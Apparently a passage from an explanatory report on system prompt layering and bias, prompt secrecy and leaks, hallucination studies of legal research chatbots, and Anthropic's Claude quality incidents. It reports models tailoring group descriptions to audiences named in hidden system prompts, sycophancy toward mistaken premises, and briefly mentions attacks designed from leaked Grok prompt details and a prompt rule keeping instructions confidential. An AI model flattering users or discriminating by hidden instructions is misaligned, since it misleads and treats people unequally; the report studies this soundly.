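The edit to Grok affected one company's prompt, but in most products several organisations add instructions, and the model has to reconcile them. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) draws on OpenAI's Model Spec to describe the usual ranking, in which the provider's platform instructions come first, the integrator's second and the user's last. If the integrator's prompt tells a cooking assistant to suggest only healthy recipes and the user asks for the richest cake possible, the model should keep to healthy recipes.

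No separate mechanism enforces this order. The model receives all the layers as one sequence of text, with markers showing which role each part came from, and it learned in training to give some roles more weight. It does this imperfectly. Earlier studies cited by Neumann and colleagues found that models often struggle to follow complicated system instructions, particularly in long conversations. Even a harmless-looking instruction can have side effects. In 2026, one meant to make Claude Code less verbose contributed to a decline in the product's quality.

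Neumann and colleagues write that each organisation in the chain can see only its own contribution. Integrators and users indeed cannot see what is added upstream of them, but the claim is too strong for a provider that hosts its own model, because it receives the integrator's text.

### The experiment

Integrators increasingly put information about the user into the system prompt to tailor the answers. Neumann and colleagues studied whether a fact about a user has a different effect there than in the user's own message. They tested six commercial models through their APIs, a flagship and a cheaper model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They drew up 50 demographic descriptors, such as "Muslim", "union leader" and "non-binary", mostly from the categories of personal data that European law specially protects.

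The experiment tested each model under five conditions. In the control, the model received no information about the user. In two others, the system prompt described the user, either with an explicit label or through hints about tastes, habits and values. In the last two, the user's message contained the label or the hints. The researchers set the temperature to zero to keep random variation small.

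The first experiment measured representational bias, meaning differences in how a model portrays groups. The model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for each of the 50 audiences, or 2,500 descriptions per condition. A classifier, a smaller model trained to judge the tone of a text, then scored each description for negative sentiment. For each described group, the researchers subtracted the lowest score given to any audience from the highest. They averaged these ranges over all 50 groups to get the bias for one placement:

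B(group) = highest negative score across audiences − lowest negative score across audiences

Bias(placement) = average of B over the 50 groups

ΔBias = Bias(system prompt) − Bias(user message)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that when the audience labels are in the system prompt, a model's descriptions of centrists score from 0.1 for its friendliest audience to 0.7 for a socialist, a range of 0.6. If the same labels are in the user's message and the scores run only from 0.15 to 0.25, the range is 0.1, and centrists contribute 0.5 to the difference before averaging. A positive ΔBias means that the model adjusted its tone to the audience more when the label was in the system prompt.

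For explicit labels the results were these:

| Company | Cheaper model | ΔBias | Flagship model | ΔBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | −0.003 | GPT-4o | 0.127 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.335 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.197 |

Placement in the system prompt increased the bias in five of the six models and made almost no difference in GPT-4o mini. Hints had a weaker effect than labels. ΔBias was 0.109 and 0.166 for the two Claude models, and −0.041 and 0.042 for the two Gemini models.

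The flagship had the larger gap in each family. Neumann and colleagues suggest that models that follow system instructions better may become more prone to discrimination at the system-prompt level. Three pairs of models are weak evidence for this, and the company seems to matter at least as much as model size, since Claude 3.5 Haiku had a bigger gap than the flagships of OpenAI and Google.

When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo", and when it identified the user as a nationalist, the model wrote that centrists lacked courage. When users stated these identities in their own messages instead, the model gave both a bland description of centrists. The tailored descriptions resemble GPT-4o's sycophancy, except that a hidden instruction triggered them.

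The wording of the prompts weakens the comparison. In the user condition, the message contained only a statement such as "I am a Christian". In the system condition, the prompt stated whom the model was talking to and also told it to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". That extra instruction probably accounts for some of the gap, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of position. It still shows what can happen when an integrator writes a prompt like this, which is a realistic scenario.

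Sentiment is also a rough proxy for bias. A model that described one group harshly to every audience would have a range of zero for that group. The researchers reduced the classifier's own biases by comparing conditions with each other, but did not remove them.

### Rankings that moved

The second experiment tested for allocative bias, which is bias in outputs that affect who gets a resource. Neumann and colleagues wrote 40 scenarios in eight areas, including healthcare, financial services and disaster response. Each had four cases for the model to rank by priority. The user's identity had no bearing on the cases, so it should not have changed the ranking.

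They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. In one scenario, about organ transplants, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked four cases A, B, C, D when a user's message identified the user as Black, and A, C, B, D when the system prompt did. Only B and C changed places, so five of the six pairs agree and τ is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. When the system prompt identified the user as Black, the model also wrote its answer in a caricature of Black American speech, which a score based on rankings does not measure.

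In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, explicit labels moved the rankings further from the control when they were in the system prompt than when they were in the user's message. Hints usually moved the rankings further than labels did. In the larger models, however, hints had a bigger effect in the user's message than in the system prompt. Direct comparisons between the two placements gave a τ below 1 for every model. The effect of model size is much less clear than in the first experiment, because the paper describes the larger models as less consistent between placements in one passage and more consistent in another.

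A changed ranking does not show whether anybody was worse off, because Kendall's τ measures only how closely two rankings agree, and the researchers did not judge which ranking was right. The experiment also had no control condition with an irrelevant sentence, such as a remark about the weather, in the same position. Language models sometimes reorder close cases after trivial wording changes, so some of the movement may have had nothing to do with identity.

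### Later tests

All six models in the study are now old, and no later test repeats it exactly on current ones. The closest is *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), which placed an identical block of rules in either the system prompt or the user's message and measured how well five newer models obeyed. Using the same text in both places isolates the effect of position better than the earlier study did. With 160 rules, Claude Haiku followed 6.6 percentage points more of them in the user's message and Qwen 35B 5.1 points more, while Gemini Flash followed 8.7 points fewer and Qwen 27B 1.8 points fewer. Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. Position still matters in most of these models, but the direction varies, so an integrator cannot assume that the system prompt always has more influence. The study measured obedience to rules, and its results may not carry over to bias.

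*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) signalled a user's group through first names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label, and its conclusions about bias differed with the signal. A provider could therefore test with one signal, find no difference and honestly report that its model treats users alike, while another signal would have revealed a difference.

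An integrator who sees only a model's final answers could also underestimate how often the model took a customer's nationality into account. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) gave coding models prompts with cues about the user's identity and examined both their reasoning text and their final answers. References to nationality were 21.6 percentage points less common in the answers than in the reasoning.

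### What an integrator can conclude from biased output

Suppose the firm behind the broadband company's assistant adds a short profile of each customer to the system prompt, and later finds that the assistant offers refunds less readily to customers whose profiles list a foreign nationality. Neumann and colleagues argue that an organisation in this position cannot tell whether the bias comes from its own prompt, from prompts added earlier in the chain or from the interaction between them.

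If the firm has pinned the model version, it can learn more by sending the same messages with the profile, without it, and with it moved into the customer's message. If the difference disappears when the firm removes the profile, the profile is part of the cause, and the firm can fix the problem immediately by leaving it out. The firm still cannot tell whether the profile would have been harmless with another model or with a different hidden instruction from the provider.

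If the difference remains after the firm deletes its entire system prompt, the cause may be the customers' own wording, the retrieved documents, the provider's hidden prompt or the weights. The firm can vary the wording and the documents, but only the provider can test its prompt and its weights separately, as OpenAI could have done in April 2025. The firm has good reason to ask the provider for that test, though it cannot yet say that the provider is at fault.

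The broadband company has fewer options because it cannot edit the prompt. It can submit pairs of test questions that differ only in the customer's details and show that the answers differ. That is enough to demand a repair, which matters more to the customers than where the fault is.

### Keeping prompts secret

Integrators have ordinary commercial reasons to keep their prompts secret. A good prompt may take months of testing, and a rival can copy it in seconds. The vendors Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed were worried about such copying. Microsoft's Azure service has suggested a prompt that tells the model to decline requests for its rules because they are "confidential and permanent".

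Companies also have security reasons for not publishing their prompts. Rehberger knew that Grok's prompt contained the user's name and location, and he used this to design attacks that would affect only a chosen person or country. A company that publishes its rules for refusing dangerous requests also lets attackers practise getting around them.

Secrecy protects less than these arguments assume, because system prompts leak. *System Prompts Leaks* collects what its contributors present as the prompts of GPT-5.3 Instant, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.2, among others. Competitors and attackers can therefore often read an approximate copy, and a safeguard that fails once they do was already weak. Ordinary users, meanwhile, have no official text to compare the copy with.

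The argument for disclosure is strongest where a company instructs its model about subjects in which the company has a stake. Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump is the obvious example, but Anthropic's models receive such instructions too. Willison quotes text from the Claude Opus 5 prompt about the US export controls that led Anthropic to suspend two of its models in June 2026. Anthropic instructs Claude to confirm the suspension, describe the controls fairly and keep its own opinions out of it. Because readers can see the wording, they can debate whether it is reasonable or too cautious.

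Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024 and logs changes to them. The published prompts leave out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use and do not apply to the API, so readers can learn little from them about products that integrators build. The Future of Life Institute found in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no prompts for their leading systems. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) again praised Anthropic for publishing its prompts and listed no progress by xAI in any area.

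For public chatbots, the case for publishing system prompts is stronger than the case against. The prompts leak anyway, many people depend on them, and Anthropic has shown that a leading company can publish its own and stay competitive. The commercial objection is stronger for an integrator's product, where the deploying organisation and its auditors most need the text and can read it under a confidentiality agreement. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) approach the problem from the user's side in *AISPA*, which provides a method for auditing the system prompts of AI applications and a public index of them.

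Providers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on the model that includes its system prompt. A regulator with that text could have compared it with Grok's output in July 2025, but would have made the same mistake as Willison unless the report also covered the code that inserted the old instructions.

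## Retrieval: legal research tools tested from the outside

A company can rarely publish the corpus behind a retrieval system the way Anthropic can publish Claude's system prompt on a web page, because the corpus may contain millions of documents, change daily and be the product the company sells. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated American legal research by selling access to such collections. In late 2023 both launched chatbots that search the collections and answer legal questions with citations. Each company is therefore an integrator that also controls most of the corpus. The law firm that subscribes is the deploying organisation, and its lawyers are the users.

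Lawyers can check legal research tools better than most people can check a chatbot, because the court opinions that the tools cite are public. The tools are therefore a good test of how much outsiders can learn about a retrieval failure without the vendor's records.

### Six steps and their failures

Suppose a lawyer asks when the "undue burden" standard applies to abortion laws. The US Supreme Court discarded that standard in 2022, in Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization, but thirty years of earlier opinions treat it as the law.

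Before a lawyer runs a search, software splits each court opinion into passages. One passage may state a rule while the sentence rejecting it is in the next. The vendor can inspect the passages and see this, but the lawyer sees only the whole opinion. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) guarded against the same problem when they prepared web pages for an experiment. If they had to split a large table, they repeated the column headings in every piece.

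The software then indexes the passages, usually with facts such as the court and the date. If the vendor updates the index once a week, a search on Tuesday can miss Monday's ruling. The vendor can check when it last updated the index, but a lawyer will notice the omission only if she already knows about the ruling.

The search step looks for passages similar to the question, but a passage with similar wording may not be relevant. For *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) asked LexisNexis's chatbot, Lexis+ AI, about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. The chatbot offered a real case called Luther v. Locke. The researchers thought this was probably because the case often mentions the word "judge" and has a plaintiff named William Luther. A user can find the error by opening the case, but only the vendor can look up the similarity scores to check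 the explanation.

Ranking orders the candidates and keeps the top few. In law, the right order depends on which court decided a case and how later courts treated it, but the text of a 1992 opinion does not show that the Supreme Court overruled it in Dobbs in 2022. A ranking by wording may therefore put the old opinion first and leave Dobbs below the cut-off. The vendor can see the full ranking, but the lawyer cannot tell whether Dobbs fell below the cut-off or was never in the corpus.

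The software pastes the remaining passages into the model's input, up to a length limit, so it can cut off the end of a long passage. The vendor has the pasted text, but the lawyer normally sees only a list of documents.

Finally, the model writes the answer, with citations. It may misread a passage or cite a case that does not support the sentence. Users are best placed to catch these errors, but they have to read the cited case to do so.

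### Getting access

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, wanted to check the vendors' advertising. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Neither company had published evidence for its claim.

The researchers asked Thomson Reuters three times for access to AI-Assisted Research, the Westlaw tool the executive had been describing, and it refused each time. At the time, it sold the tool only to law firms. The researchers tested its Ask Practical Law AI instead, which searches practice guides by the company's lawyers, not cases. When the first version of the study appeared in May 2024, LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) objected that it quoted the "nearly zero" claim without mentioning that the claim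 was about a different product. In a statement printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters complained that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for a purpose it was not built for.

Thomson Reuters then granted access to the Westlaw tool, and the researchers ran their questions on it between 23 and 27 May. Stanford HAI's summary, *AI on Trial* (2024), added the results on 30 May. The Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as the product the researchers had tested in its place.

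LexisNexis's terms of service prohibit automated queries, so the researchers pasted 202 questions into each product's chat window by hand. They also asked GPT-4 the same questions without giving it any documents to search. They had publicly registered the questions beforehand, so they couldn't select ones the tools got wrong. Of the 202, 80 were general research questions, 70 depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One false-premise question asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

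People with legal training scored every answer. Another reader scored 48 of them again without seeing the first scores, and the two sets of scores matched on 85.4%.

### What counted as a hallucination

Magesh and colleagues defined a hallucination as an answer that is either incorrect or misgrounded. An answer was incorrect if it contained any false statement. A correct answer was misgrounded if it cited a source that did not support it. For example, an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is grounded if it cites Obergefell v. Hodges and misgrounded if it cites Miranda v. Arizona, a case about police questioning. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

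This definition of hallucination is much broader than LexisNexis's. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could link to Brown v. Board of Education in reply to every question and still have "hallucination-free" citations in the narrow sense, because the case exists.

The table gives the results for each system. The last column, calculated from the researchers' counts, leaves out the incomplete answers.

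| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4 without retrieval | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI clearly did better than GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI had a low hallucination rate mainly because it seldom gave a full answer. When the Westlaw tool, which appeared to run on GPT-4, gave a full answer, it was hardly more reliable than GPT-4 alone. Its answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and one false statement was enough for an answer to count as a hallucination. The comparison probably overstates the legal tools' advantage over GPT-4, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which would tend to turn refusals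 into wrong answers.

### Assigning causes by hand

Each legal tool displayed the documents it had retrieved, but not the exact passages the model received. The researchers compared the documents with the answer and assigned one or more likely causes to each hallucination, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Likely cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
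| Inapplicable authority (wrong court, wrong law or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Sycophancy | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Outside testers' evidence was strongest for reasoning errors. The Westlaw tool credited a court with recognising players' intellectual property rights in the online game Second Life, but the passage it cited described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game. Retrieval had found the right text, and the model had misread it. Testers could also identify sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a mistaken assumption in the question, from the question and answer alone, but it was rare.

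It was harder to tell from the outputs why a tool had cited inapplicable authority. Lexis+ AI answered a question about a bankruptcy deadline with a case about deadlines in tax court. Any lawyer can see that this is the wrong case, but the researchers could not tell whether the excerpt left out the fact that the case was about tax or the model received that fact and failed to use it.

The causes of poor retrieval were even harder to identify. When the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, which is unrelated. They could see that the tool had retrieved the wrong document, but not why. The right one may have ranked too low, been split in a way that hid it, or been missing from the corpus, and each problem would need a different repair. Only someone with access to the vendor's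 corpus and ranking could find out which it was. A gap in the corpus is especially plausible for Ask Practical Law AI, which had no cases to search.

The Westlaw tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspected that the software added citations after the model had written the text, and left out any case that Westlaw's own checking service had flagged as no longer good law. If they are right, a safeguard against bad citations left readers without their best warning about the statements most likely to be false. They inferred this from the tool's answers, and only Thomson Reuters could confirm it.

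Lexis+ AI's answers also changed during the study, and the researchers could not tell whether the underlying model had changed or LexisNexis had altered its own software. The causes in the table are therefore informed guesses, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not identify a single point of failure for each hallucination. Similarly, an integrator that uses a model name whose underlying version can change may not know why its answers got worse.

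### The vendors' replies

After the update, Thomson Reuters published a response by Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management. He said internal tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers really ask. Two lawyers graded each answer in those tests, and a more senior one settled disagreements. He suggested that the study had found more errors partly because it used types of questions the company rarely or never saw.

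The study's counts give this explanation little support. The questions most likely to be unusual are those with false premises and those asking for a case's year, author or citation. Without them, the Westlaw tool's hallucination rate rises from 33% to 37%. Thomson Reuters may have had other questions in mind, or its graders may have excused a small error in a long answer. Outsiders cannot check, because its reply included neither the questions nor the grading rules. Magesh and colleagues did not claim to have measured the error rate in everyday use, and noted that only the vendors know what lawyers typically ask.

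Jeff Pfeifer of LexisNexis told Legal Dive that the Stanford researchers had not contacted his company and that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate. LexisNexis also used the study as publicity. Its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* promoted an accuracy rate more than three times that of the Thomson Reuters product, but said the company promised "not perfection", only that linked citations were free of hallucination. Pfeifer explained that "linked" meant a user could open the reference through a hyperlink.

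### Tests since 2024

These rates describe products from spring 2024. LexisNexis released a second-generation version soon afterwards, and the underlying models have improved greatly since then. In October 2025 the benchmarking company Vals AI compared three legal tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT and with human lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) gives the main finding in its title. But Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* reports that all the market leaders were missing, so the test provides no direct evidence about Westlaw or Lexis+ AI. In an earlier report on other legal tasks, Vals AI recorded that LexisNexis had withdrawn Lexis+ AI after the initial evaluation.

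Later evidence about the two leading products is more anecdotal. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools wrote reasonable-sounding answers but often cited cases that did not support them, which became clear only on reading the cases. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author had taken statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. It also cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026.

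The tracker cannot show whether the legal tools are getting worse, because many more people now use AI to write court papers. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) also reports that most incidents in the tracker involved consumer chatbots, not commercial legal research platforms. It found that LexisNexis published few technical details about a newer tool for comparing the laws of all fifty states, so outsiders trying to diagnose its errors are in much the same position as the Stanford researchers were.

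### Did the passages contain an answer?

Joren and colleagues, most of them at Google, developed a test that could have settled many of the cases that Magesh and colleagues left open. They call the context sufficient if the retrieved passages contain enough information for a plausible answer to the question. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", a passage saying that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the passage adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

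The test separates two kinds of failure. If the answer is wrong and the context was sufficient, the model failed to use the context. If the answer is wrong and the context was insufficient, retrieval failed, and the model made things worse by answering anyway. Labeling the context as sufficient or insufficient doesn't require knowing the right answer. Joren and colleagues had people label 115 pairs of questions and passages, chosen to be difficult, then gave Gemini 1.5 Pro one worked example and had it label the same pairs. Its labels matched the human ones 93% of the time, so a company could run the test automatically on many answers.

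They then gave the same 115 questions and passages to several models:

| | Sufficient context: wrong | Sufficient context: declined | Insufficient context: wrong | Insufficient context: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

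The context was sufficient for 63 of the 115 questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 2 wrong answers with sufficient context and 19 without it, which suggests that its owner should work on retrieval. Gemma, a smaller model given the same passages, gave 16 wrong answers with sufficient context and 18 without it, so better retrieval would have left nearly half of its errors in place.

All of these models date from 2024, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes of both kinds. On three standard question sets, the leading models correctly answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient context, sometimes because they knew the answer from training and sometimes by guessing between yes and no. An integrator that blocked every answer with insufficient context would lose these correct answers. Joren and colleagues got better results by combining the label with the model's own estimate of its confidence,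 which raised by 2–10% the share of given answers that were correct.

In the broadband example, suppose the customer was owed a refund of £24, or £6 a day for four days, but the assistant promised £32. If the retrieved policy stated the £6 rate, the model made the mistake. If the retrieved passages contained no rate, retrieval failed. But if they contained last year's rate of £8, the context counts as sufficient and the model used it correctly. Under the test, neither retrieval nor the model is then at fault, although the customer received a wrong answer.

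Joren and colleagues deliberately allowed for this because they wanted a test that works when nobody knows the truth. But it matters a great deal in law, where an overruled opinion can supply a clear and plausible answer. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should judge each claim by whether its source supports it for the relevant jurisdiction and date, and whether the source still has authority. That requires legal knowledge as well as the passages.

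To run the sufficient-context test, a party needs the question and the exact passages that the model received. The integrator has both if its trace stores them. The model provider also receives both, but may have agreed not to keep them. The Stanford researchers had only the list of documents. Testing the full text of each document would have led them to blame the model too often, because a document may contain the answer when the excerpt did not. If the passages were insufficient, even the integrator learns only that retrieval failed. To find out why, it has to search the corpus for a passage that would have answered the question.

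### Three partial views of a corpus

A corpus often has more than one owner. LexisNexis advertises that Lexis+ AI can search a law firm's own documents, so one answer may draw on both public cases and a private memo. The memo's author, the firm and the vendor each know different things about the corpus.

Suppose a partner wrote a memo on abortion law in 2021. She knows that Dobbs made it obsolete in 2022, but may not know that the chatbot searches it. The vendor can see when the file was last modified and when its software last copied it. If somebody corrected a typo in 2023, those dates would make the memo look newer than Dobbs.

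The firm knows who is allowed to read which files, and the vendor knows which account the search uses. The firm may keep two teams apart because they act for rival clients. If the search account can open everything, one team's confidential material can appear in the other team's answers. If the search respects each lawyer's permissions, it leaves out files she cannot open, and she may not realize the answer is incomplete. To spot either problem, somebody has to compare the firm's rules with the vendor's settings.

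Gaps are the hardest to see because nothing in an answer shows that a document is missing. The vendor may see in its logs that searches on a certain subject return only weak matches, but not whether better documents exist. A records clerk may know that nobody scanned the files from before 2010. The firm's lawyers know which subjects matter to their clients, but a fluent answer with working links gives them little reason to ask the clerk.

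## Serving and product software: two declines in Claude's quality, 2025 and 2026

The legal research vendors had the records that could have confirmed or refuted the Stanford researchers' guesses. Anthropic had most of the records about its own Claude models, and still struggled when users complained that Claude was getting worse, in August 2025 and again in March 2026. It trained the models, ran the service, and wrote the product behind many of the complaints, Claude Code, which reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. Even so, the first decline had lasted six weeks before Anthropic published a full explanation, and the second had lasted seven.

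The two episodes looked much the same to users, with Claude working well for some people and being strangely careless for others. Both times the faults were outside the model's weights, in the serving layer in 2025 and in Claude Code in 2026. Claude Code decides what the model receives and how long it may think.

### August and September 2025: the servers

Anthropic offers Claude through its own API and the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults.

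The earliest was a routing mistake. Anthropic was preparing servers for a context window of a million tokens, meaning a model could take in a million words or parts of words at once. From 5 August its software sent some ordinary short requests to those servers, which gave worse answers for reasons Anthropic did not explain. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August a routine change to the load-balancing software, which spreads requests across servers, misrouted many more. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

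About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A small share of requests could affect that many people because each person sends many requests. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of at least one going to the wrong server. The chances were not independent, however, because Anthropic's routing is "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to return to the same server. One user could therefore get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague noticed nothing.

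On Amazon's platform the misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. An integrator that rented Sonnet 4 through Amazon was therefore much less exposed to misrouting than one that rented it from Anthropic.

The next fault was easier to notice. On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers began to give a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. This lasted until 28 August for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

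The remaining fault was in a compiler, the program that turns engineers' code into instructions for a chip. To write each token, Claude calculates a probability for every candidate, keeps the most likely ones and picks among them at random. Its models are too big for one chip, so the software has to compare probabilities stored across many chips. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers found that their TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they added a workaround. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens highest.

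In late August 2025 the engineers rewrote this code, believed they had fixed the underlying problem, and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a worse bug. The code used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and for certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together) this method returned completely wrong results. For example, if a model gives "Paris" a 90% probability and splits the other 10% among a few poor alternatives, but the method misses "Paris", the answer will be one of the poor alternatives. The bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools, so a prompt could fail once and work the next time.

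Anthropic confirmed the compiler bug in Haiku 3.5 and found reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too as a precaution. Neither the corrupted output nor the compiler bug affected Amazon's or Google's customers.

Anthropic's public explanation changed during the investigation. In its first notice, which Willison quoted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the company attributed 56.5 hours of worse answers from Opus 4.1 to an update to the serving software. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), then listed two different faults on 9 September, affecting Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5, and added Opus 3 on 12 September. Anthropic published the full account of three faults on 17 September. A customer who used Sonnet 4 and had read only the first notice would have wrongly concluded that the trouble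 was in its own software.

### March and April 2026: the product

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), published on 23 April, again gives three causes. All three were in the harness, the software around the model, and they affected Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's API worked normally throughout.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. The setting controls how long the model thinks before it acts, and longer thinking generally gives better results. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Anthropic's tests showed slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter waits. Users could change the setting back, and Anthropic kept making it more prominent, but most people kept the default. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April.

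Anthropic had made this change deliberately, so it did not need to discover the change. It had explained its reasons in a message inside the product but misjudged how much the difference would matter to users.

The change of 26 March contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that Claude has a record of why it made each edit. It also relies on a cache, a stored copy of input that the servers have already processed, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. The cache expires if the user is away too long, and the servers must then process the whole session again when the user returns. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, gave the extreme example of a session with 900,000 tokens. To cut the cost of this reprocessing, Anthropic decided to delete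 old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour.

The code instead deleted it on every later turn. Claude kept working but gradually lost track of the reasons for its actions, and became forgetful and repetitive. The repeated deletions also caused cache misses, which made requests cost more. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage allowances were running out too fast. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

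The final change, on 16 April, added a line to the system prompt. Opus 4.7, released that day, tends to write a lot, and the line told it to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final answers to at most 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

### Removing prompt lines one at a time

Anthropic found the effect of the length limit by ablation, the method xAI used on Grok's instructions in July 2025. Anthropic's engineers removed lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations to measure each line's effect. On one evaluation, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the length limit.

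The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because only one of the evaluations showed the drop and Anthropic did not publish how many it ran or how large they were. A company that runs enough tests will see a 3% drop somewhere by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the drop was the same in two models, and deleting one sentence has almost no downside, so acting on the result was sensible.

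Removing one line at a time also misses some causes. If two lines both demand short answers, deleting either one may change very little because the other still applies. The engineers could then wrongly clear both. Anthropic says the length limit did its damage in combination with other prompt changes. To measure such combinations, it would have to remove lines in pairs, and a prompt of 100 lines contains 4,950 pairs. But trying another prompt takes minutes, while OpenAI would have needed new training runs in April 2025, so a provider has much less excuse for not testing prompts.

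Only Anthropic could run this test on the product as it stood, with the official prompt and a fixed model. InfoQ reports that a user got better results with a script that counteracted the brevity instructions, and it treats this as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis. Because the script counteracted several instructions at once, the result supports the general suspicion about brevity but provides little evidence about that one line.

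### Telling the layers apart

A developer who could reach Claude by more than one route could have learned a lot without Anthropic's help. The table shows the results that Anthropic's two accounts imply.

| Test | Late August 2025 | Late March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Send the same requests to Anthropic's API and to Amazon's platform | More bad answers from Anthropic's API | No difference |
| Do the same task in Claude Code and in a program that calls the API directly | Bad answers from both | Bad answers from Claude Code only |
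| Start a new session | May help, by reaching a different server | Helps, by ending the deletion of reasoning |

Starting a new session, which is what most people try first, would have helped in both episodes but would not have shown the cause. The other two tests distinguish problems in the serving layer from problems in the product, but they are slow. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, a developer would need to send several hundred to see more than a couple of bad answers, and would have to recognise those answers as unusual.

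### Why it took weeks

In both years the changes overlapped, and each affected a different group of users. Complaints about Thai characters and forgetful coding sessions do not look related, and a user with neither problem would dismiss both. Anthropic wrote that the 2025 reports had pointed to no single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August that year, nobody immediately connected them with the load balancing change, because it was routine.

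Early reports were also hard to distinguish from the usual complaints. Willison remarked that complaints about a model getting worse often turn out to be unfounded. A company that receives such complaints all the time can reasonably assume this, but in these two episodes the assumption delayed the investigation.

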